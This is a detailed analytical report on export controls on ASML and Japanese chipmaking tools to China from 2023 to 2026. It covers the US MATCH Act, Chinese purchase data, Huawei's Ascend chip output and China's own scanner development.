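Reinette Klever, the Dutch foreign trade minister, signed an order covering the older scanners on 2 September 2024. It appeared four days later in the Staatscourant's *Bijlage behorende bij de Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders* (2024). From 7 September ASML applied to the Dutch government instead of the American one for licences to export the 1970i and 1980i. The Dutch requirement was wider than the American one because it covered every buyer outside the EU, including factories that made only older chips, but its effect depends on which licences the government grants. The change returned licensing decisions on these scanners to the Netherlands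 and brought the Dutch list closer to what CSIS had inferred eighteen months earlier.

Washington again combined pressure with exemptions in its next big revision, on 2 December 2024. It added 140 companies to the Entity List and expanded the foreign direct product rule to cover foreign-made chipmaking tools that contain any chip of American origin. Almost every modern chipmaking tool contains chips. A chip counts as American if American machines helped to make it, so CSIS concluded that "effectively all chips on earth" qualify.

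The Commerce Department's rule exempted tools exported from the Netherlands, Japan and about thirty other countries. It did not exempt South Korean toolmakers, but the department could add them if their government adopted equivalent controls. The Dutch and Japanese governments thus kept control of their own licensing, but the rule would apply to their companies if the United States withdrew the exemption.

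Both allies kept adding items. On 13 January 2025, Klever signed another extension, mainly covering measuring and inspection equipment. It was published in the Staatscourant's *Bijlage behorende bij de Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders* (2025) and took effect that April. In 2024, Japan added electron microscopes for examining chips, along with technology for a new type of transistor. In 2025, it added another group of semiconductor and quantum-computing items.

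A later version of the Dutch list, in the Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Staatssecretaris van Buitenlandse Zaken van 20 november 2025* (2025), shows the effect. By then the list included tools that find defects of 21 nm or less on a patterned wafer, tools that measure overlay to within 0.5 nm, several more kinds of deposition and cleaning tool, and software that optimises the patterns for DUV lithography. One entry covers equipment that would raise a controlled scanner's output by as little as 1%. Without that entry, a Chinese factory might have bought upgrades for scanners it already owned.

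The November 2025 order also recorded that the European Commission had added many of the Dutch items to the EU's common control list in September, with effect from 15 November. The table that converts old Dutch codes to new EU ones indicates that these included scanners with an overlay of 1.50 nm or less. All 27 member states now require a licence for the NXT:2000i and its successors. The older scanners, with an overlay between 1.50 and 2.40 nm, remained on the Dutch national list. The Commission made the change through a delegated act, which lets it update the list without Russia's consent in the Wassenaar Arrangement.

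### The MATCH Act

A group of U.S. senators thought this piecemeal alignment was inadequate. On 13 April 2026 the Republican Pete Ricketts introduced the *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026), with another Republican, Jim Risch, and the Democrats Andy Kim and Chuck Schumer. The sponsors argue that adversaries are exploiting gaps between national controls. They want allied rules to match so that Chinese buyers cannot get around them and companies from all the supplier countries compete on equal terms. They also want to end Chinese toolmakers' access to American and allied parts, one of the gaps that Wolf identified in 2023.

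The bill as introduced would require American officials to press each allied supplier country for two kinds of control, and would allow 150 days from enactment for the negotiations. The first is a country-wide ban, in the form of a licence requirement with a policy of refusal, on sales of key tools to China and other "countries of concern". These tools include certain etching and deposition equipment and all immersion DUV scanners, so the ban would cover the 1970i and 1980i whatever the buyer intended to make. Factories in China that foreign companies already own would be exempt from this ban.

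The second control would require allies to refuse licences to supply or service tools at any plant belonging to SMIC, Huawei, the chipmaker Hua Hong, China's main memory-chip producers or its toolmakers. This would end the distinction between SMIC's advanced plants and its older ones. The bill defines servicing to include remote diagnosis, software updates and training.

If an ally did not act in time, the Commerce Department would have to impose the controls on that country's exports. Officials could extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days, if the ally was taking verifiable steps towards its own controls. The American controls would use the foreign direct product rule and a threshold of zero for American content, so almost any chip inside an ASML scanner could make the scanner subject to them. The December 2024 exemption would no longer protect a government that declined to match the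 American controls. Washington could lift its controls once the ally had adopted equivalent ones, but would have to restore them if the ally later weakened its own.

The bill lets allies adopt "other policies that have the same practical effect" instead of a formal country-wide ban. The Netherlands could in principle keep its country-neutral list and refuse every application for China. But Washington would then set the outcome, replacing the case-by-case judgment that Schreinemacher had presented as the basis of Dutch policy.

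The Dutch government rejected the proposed US MATCH Act in November 2026. It told Politico that the bill's reach over ASML's sales in China was unacceptable between partners (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). The government objected on grounds of sovereignty and the economic risk to ASML, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026). Japan faces the same demand, since the bill would also restrict Tokyo Electron's sales.

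The disagreement is partly about facts that only governments have. The gaps between the American and allied rules are public, but how much China gains from them depends largely on how many licences the Dutch and Japanese governments grant, and for which factories. Some sales need no licence at all, such as those of unlisted Japanese tools to an advanced factory, so stricter licensing decisions alone would not close those gaps.

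By early December the bill was close to becoming part of the National Defense Authorization Act, the defence bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reported on 4 December that Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, had agreed the day before to attach it. His was the last approval the bill's backers needed to do so. Negotiators had kept the 150-day period but replaced an outright ban on servicing restricted tools in China with a requirement that companies such as ASML get American permission.

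Congress had not yet released the text of the defence bill or voted on it, so other provisions may also differ from the April version. If the measure becomes law in the second half of December with its deadlines unchanged, the Netherlands and Japan will have until May 2027 to match the American controls, or until August if Washington grants the extension.

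## What China could still buy and the AI chips it could make

The Dutch list took effect on 1 September 2023, seven months after the deal, but a Dutch licence let ASML keep shipping two of its newest immersion scanners, the NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i, for the rest of the year. Late that year the Dutch government revoked part of the licence. According to ASML's *Statement regarding partial revocation export license* (2024), the decision affected a small number of customers in China and would not materially change the company's financial outlook for 2023.

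The licence period matches one of the alleged informal terms of the deal, that ASML would stop these sales completely by January 2024. It is not evidence for the other alleged term, a limit on how many machines ASML could ship before then.

### The buying surge

In January 2023 ASML expected its sales to China to hold steady that year at about €2.2 billion, Sterling reported. Instead, revenue from shipments to China tripled, according to the market research firm Counterpoint Research. ASML kept underestimating Chinese demand for the next two years.

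| Year | What ASML expected from China | China's share of ASML's system sales |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | | 14% |
| 2023 | Steady sales of about €2.2 billion | 29% |
| 2024 | A 10–15% loss of sales to export restrictions | 41% |
| 2025 | A share of about 25% | 33% |
| 2026 | About 20% of total sales | Not yet reported |

The shares for 2022 and 2023 come from TrendForce, another research firm, and those for 2024 and 2025 come from Zacks' *ASML's Revenue Mix is Changing*. TechNode's *ASML forecasts 10-15% sales drop in Chinese market this year* (2024) and Caixin Global's *ASML Expects China Revenue Drop Following Backlog-Fueled Surge* (2026) report the later forecasts.

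ASML's system sales, which cover machines but not servicing, came to €21.8 billion in 2024 and €24.5 billion in 2025, according to its *Annual Report 2025*. China therefore bought about €8.9 billion of machines in 2024 and €8.1 billion in 2025. Its share fell mainly because ASML sold more elsewhere. ASML forecast total sales of €34 to 39 billion for 2026, and 20% of that would still be about €7 to 8 billion.

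ASML's executives attributed the jump in 2023 to a backlog. Roger Dassen, the chief financial officer, said the company was filling orders from late 2022. Peter Wennink wrote in a message reprinted by TechPowerUp that over the previous two years Chinese customers had received far fewer machines than they ordered, and that ASML could supply them once other customers postponed deliveries.

CSIS thinks stockpiling is the most likely explanation for the industry-wide surge. In July 2024 the heads of ASML and ASM International told investors that Chinese chipmakers would probably buy less soon because they were struggling to "digest" their purchases. CSIS infers that many tools had not yet been installed. Stockpiling is compatible with the other explanation, a backlog of orders from 2022, because Chinese buyers who ordered late that year, just after the October rules, had good reason to expect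 more restrictions. But the backlog is a weaker explanation for 2024, when China's share rose again.

The most detailed sales data come from *Selling the Forges of the Future*, an October 2025 report by the US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party. It uses figures from ASML, Tokyo Electron, Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, which make an estimated 80–85% of the world's chipmaking tools. China spent $38 billion on the five companies' products and services in 2024, 66% more than in 2022. The committee wants much stricter controls, but the figures come from the companies, and the committee assumed they were accurate.

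China's share of the immersion scanners ASML sold, by number of machines, rose from 26% in 2022 to 45% in 2023 and 70% in 2024. The Dutch list cut off Chinese factories' access to the best of these scanners, the 2050i and 2100i. Between 2023 and 2024, Chinese orders for those two models fell to zero, while orders for the next best, the older 1980i, nearly tripled. Sales stayed high in 2025, and ASML's DUV business in China was stronger than the company had expected. By then the 1980i also needed a Dutch licence, so the Dutch government was presumably still granting some.

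Japanese toolmakers' sales to China also held up. China provided as much as 44% of Tokyo Electron's revenue in 2024, according to Caixin Global's *U.S. House Panel Urges Tighter Curbs on Chip Equipment Exports to China* (2025). CSIS found that Tokyo Electron and Advantest had both grown faster in China than in the rest of the world.

The committee also looked at sales to Chinese firms that were already on one of three US restriction lists when they bought the tools. Between 2022 and 2024, the three American companies' combined sales to such firms fell by 56%, to $786 million, while those of ASML and Tokyo Electron more than tripled, to about $4.2 billion. ASML sold $2.98 billion, but most of its sales cannot have replaced American ones, because no American company makes scanners. Tokyo Electron's $1.23 billion is better evidence of backfilling, since it competes directly with the American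 firms.

American controls also had gaps. Lam's sales to Chinese firms that Washington had listed by February 2025 rose from $1.7 billion in 2023 to $3.7 billion in 2024, mostly because Lam sold to firms that were not yet listed at the time. The committee suspects that these firms were stand-ins for companies already under restrictions.

### Making AI chips without EUV

China can get computing power for AI by buying foreign chips, renting access to chips in other countries, or making its own. The United States has separate rules for chip sales and for remote access to chips. The January 2023 deal covered chipmaking tools, so it directly affects only the chips China can make.

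In August 2023 Huawei began selling the Mate 60 Pro, a phone with a processor that SMIC had made at 7 nm using immersion scanners and multiple patterning instead of EUV. The phone is poor evidence about the deal, although many people took it as proof that the controls had failed. It went on sale a few days before the Dutch list took effect and about five weeks after the Japanese one, and SMIC must have installed the tools to make its processor well before then.

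The House committee says SMIC can also use the 1980i to make 7 nm chips in large volume, though apparently with much lower efficiency and yield. The newer scanners on the Dutch list can reach 5 nm and in some cases 3 nm, probably also at reduced yields. The Dutch list therefore left SMIC a way to make 7 nm chips but took away the machines best suited to making more advanced ones. The newer scanners' better overlay would probably have raised SMIC's 7 nm yields too, but the committee gives no yield figures from which to estimate the gain.

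SMIC's capacity at advanced nodes has grown only modestly since 2020, according to the committee, and Chinese companies have a low single-digit share of the world market for advanced logic chips. The committee attributes this partly to American, Dutch and Japanese controls but does not separate their effects.

### How many AI chips Huawei makes

Huawei designs the Ascend series, China's best-known AI chips. The House committee collected three estimates of its output in 2025:

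- The US government assessed that Huawei would make no more than 200,000 Ascend chips in China.
- Press reports put output at the equivalent of 250,000 Ascend 910Cs, then Huawei's most powerful model.
- One outside analysis expected 800,000 910Cs, because Huawei could draw on a stockpile that it may have obtained in breach of export controls.

The committee gives no calculation for the first two. The disagreement may be partly about what to count, since chips made from stockpiled foreign parts are weak evidence of what Chinese factories can produce.

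The committee expected American companies to produce and deploy more than 14 million AI chips in the United States in 2025. By number, Huawei's output would be between 1% and 6% of that. The gap in computing power was probably wider, because many of the American chips were Nvidia's Blackwell models, which have roughly two to four times the performance of a 910C. If the American chips averaged twice the performance of a 910C, Huawei's output would fall to between 0.7% and 3% of the American total in computing power. This is only a rough comparison with Nvidia, since the 14 million includes other companies' chips and leaves out those Nvidia sold for use abroad.

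Memory may limit Huawei more than processors do. An AI chip needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of DRAM placed next to the processor to supply it with data quickly. The analysis that forecast 800,000 chips in 2025 also forecast a fall to about 300,000 in 2026 if China could not make more HBM. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reported that no Chinese manufacturer was yet making HBM in volume in late November 2026. Huawei was shipping its own HBM without naming the source. Whether Huawei's chip output fell, and by how much, depends largely on how much HBM that source can provide.

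In September Huawei said it would release the training version of its Ascend 960 three quarters early, but it also admitted that supply could not keep up (Peddie, 2026, *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*). The earlier release will help little if Huawei cannot make enough of the chips.

Market-share forecasts are more favorable to Chinese chipmakers, but these companies can gain share simply because Nvidia sells less in China, even if the country ends up with fewer chips than it wants. In *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market*, Deng (2026) reported that Huawei and a smaller Chinese rival, Cambricon, were set to dominate the country's AI server market. Analysts cited in Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* expected domestic chips to take nearly all of it.

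### Chinese scanners

In October 2025 the House committee wrote that China had not yet produced a commercially viable DUV scanner. In June 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expected China to make immersion scanners on a commercial scale only in the mid-2030s. A month later The Information, a technology news site, reported that a state-backed company in Shanghai had begun mass production. It cited two people familiar with the programme and said SMIC, Hua Hong and the memory maker CXMT would receive the first machines in 2026. ASML's shares fell more than 7% in a day, according to ChinaTechNews' *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026).

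The manufacturer appears to be Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology. It had delivered its first five immersion scanners by the end of July, according to DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026). *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes* (Li, 2026) calls this a move towards "limited commercial deployment". China produces about five machines a year, compared with ASML's 130, according to *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026).

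Five machines make the mid-2030s forecast for commercial scale look too late, but they are too few to refute it. The scanners' performance is also unknown. The factories are testing them for 28 nm chips, which need much less multiple patterning than 7 nm chips, so a scanner can pass and still have too large an overlay error for AI chips.

Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment, the older Chinese scanner maker, said in November that more than 90% of the key components in its latest machines for making chips on wafers came from China. DIGITIMES reported this in *China's lithography ambitions gain ground as SMEE claims 90% local sourcing* (2026). If the claim is accurate, a ban on foreign parts would harm the company less than it would have in 2023. The remaining components could still matter a great deal if they include the hardest ones to replace.

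China is much further from a working EUV scanner. James reported in August 2026 that a Chinese prototype had not yet made any chips. In October the Shanghai start-up Langdao Silex showed a 15-watt prototype EUV light source, while ASML's production scanners use several hundred watts. A weaker source takes longer to expose each wafer, so a factory can make fewer chips with it. In *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*, Li (2026) put the device three to five years from mass production. Jo (2026) was similarly sceptical in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*.

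### The EUV allegation of June 2026

In June 2026 Bloomberg reported that US officials suspected China already had one of ASML's EUV scanners. Citing people familiar with the talks, it said Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, had told ASML's executives in several meetings that such a machine might be operating there. *ASML denies US accusation an advanced machine reached China* (Gore-Langton, 2026) summarises the report and ASML's reply that it had never shipped an EUV machine to China, or any part specially designed for one.

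That denial covers only ASML's own shipments, and a customer elsewhere could in theory have passed a machine on. ASML says each scanner weighs about 180 tonnes and needs constant servicing, so nobody could move or run one without the company noticing. Anonymous US officials also accused ASML of exporting EUV-related equipment, which it denies. They would not show Bloomberg any evidence, and none has become public. The physical difficulties also make the allegation hard to believe. If it were true, it would point to a breach of the 2019 EUV ban and have little bearing on the newer rules on immersion scanners.

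### Do controls speed up Chinese toolmaking?

In October 2026 Dassen told reporters that the MATCH Act would speed up China's development of competing technology, according to a Reuters report relayed in Zhang's *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive* (2026). That same week ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, dismissed the threat from Chinese scanner makers. Caixin's *光刻机巨头ASML三季度营收创新高 开始接洽2030年订单* (2026) quotes him as saying that their progress was not significant and that they lacked drive.

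The two remarks can be reconciled. A Chinese factory has little reason to accept a worse domestic scanner unless a ban stops it from buying ASML's. Both remarks also serve ASML's interests, since about a fifth of its sales are at stake.

CSIS replies that the 2015 roadmap, which predates the controls, also called for Chinese companies to supply 30% of the tools for 20–14 nm chips before 2025. In data CSIS collected, research spending by the eight largest listed Chinese toolmakers grew very fast from 2015 and somewhat more slowly after 2021. If a simple version of ASML's argument were right, it would have grown faster after October 2022. China also came to dominate solar-cell equipment, which the United States never restricted.

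These data lack the figures most needed to resolve the dispute, those for Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment and Huawei's toolmaking subsidiaries. Both are important to Chinese lithography, but they do not publish their spending. CSIS also offers a second explanation for the slowdown: stockpiling of foreign tools temporarily reduced demand for Chinese ones. It does not claim to have settled which explanation is right.

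Chinese toolmakers' share of the world market rose from 1.3% in 2020 to 3.2% in 2023, according to the House committee. Estimates of their share of the Chinese market in 2023 range from 9.6%, CSIS's own figure, to about 15%. James reported that by August 2026 they were outselling KLA. Their growth began before the January 2023 deal, and they are strongest in etching and deposition, where American controls were stricter than allied ones.

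One of CSIS's own examples partly supports ASML's argument. In 2019 the memory maker YMTC and its suppliers assigned more than 800 people full-time to replacing American technology because they feared future US controls, although no significant ones yet applied to the company. But CSIS argues that being determined to replace foreign tools is different from being able to do so. Until October 2022, American companies could legally sell parts and expertise to most Chinese toolmakers, and the new rules took much of that help away.

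The Dutch and Japanese rules did less to hinder Chinese toolmakers. They gave Chinese factories a reason to look for other suppliers, but left toolmakers free to buy unlisted Dutch and Japanese parts. This fits CSIS's general warning that half measures have nearly all the drawbacks of strict controls and few of the benefits.

The arrival of Chinese immersion scanners in 2026 can support either side. They came later than the date set in the 2015 roadmap, which suggests that the controls did not push China ahead of its own plans. But they also came less than three years after the Dutch list took effect, which fits ASML's argument. Neither comparison shows when China would have built them if ASML had remained free to sell its best machines.

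### Why the deal's own effect is hard to isolate

SMIC would have struggled to move beyond 7 nm even without the deal, because the Dutch government had withheld EUV scanners since 2019. The October 2022 rules then cut its advanced plants off from American deposition, etching and inspection tools. Chinese state funding, by contrast, helped the country's chipmakers. The House committee estimates that the government's main chip investment fund has raised about $100 billion since 2014, on top of $73 billion in direct funding between 2014 and 2021.

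The change in ASML's orders is easier to attribute to the restrictions, since Chinese purchases of the 2050i and 2100i stopped when the Dutch rules took full effect. Converting that change into a number of AI chips would require SMIC's yields with the older scanners and a good estimate of what they would have been with the newer ones. Japan's contribution is even harder to measure, because the 23 items it restricted cover many process steps and Tokyo Electron's total sales do not show which tools Chinese factories failed to get.

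Memory supply further complicates any estimate. If a shortage of high-bandwidth memory limited Ascend production in 2026, better scanners for making processors would have added few finished AI chips that year. The loss of those scanners would matter more once China had enough memory. The tool controls may also have contributed to the memory shortage, since factories also need advanced deposition, etching and lithography tools to make DRAM.
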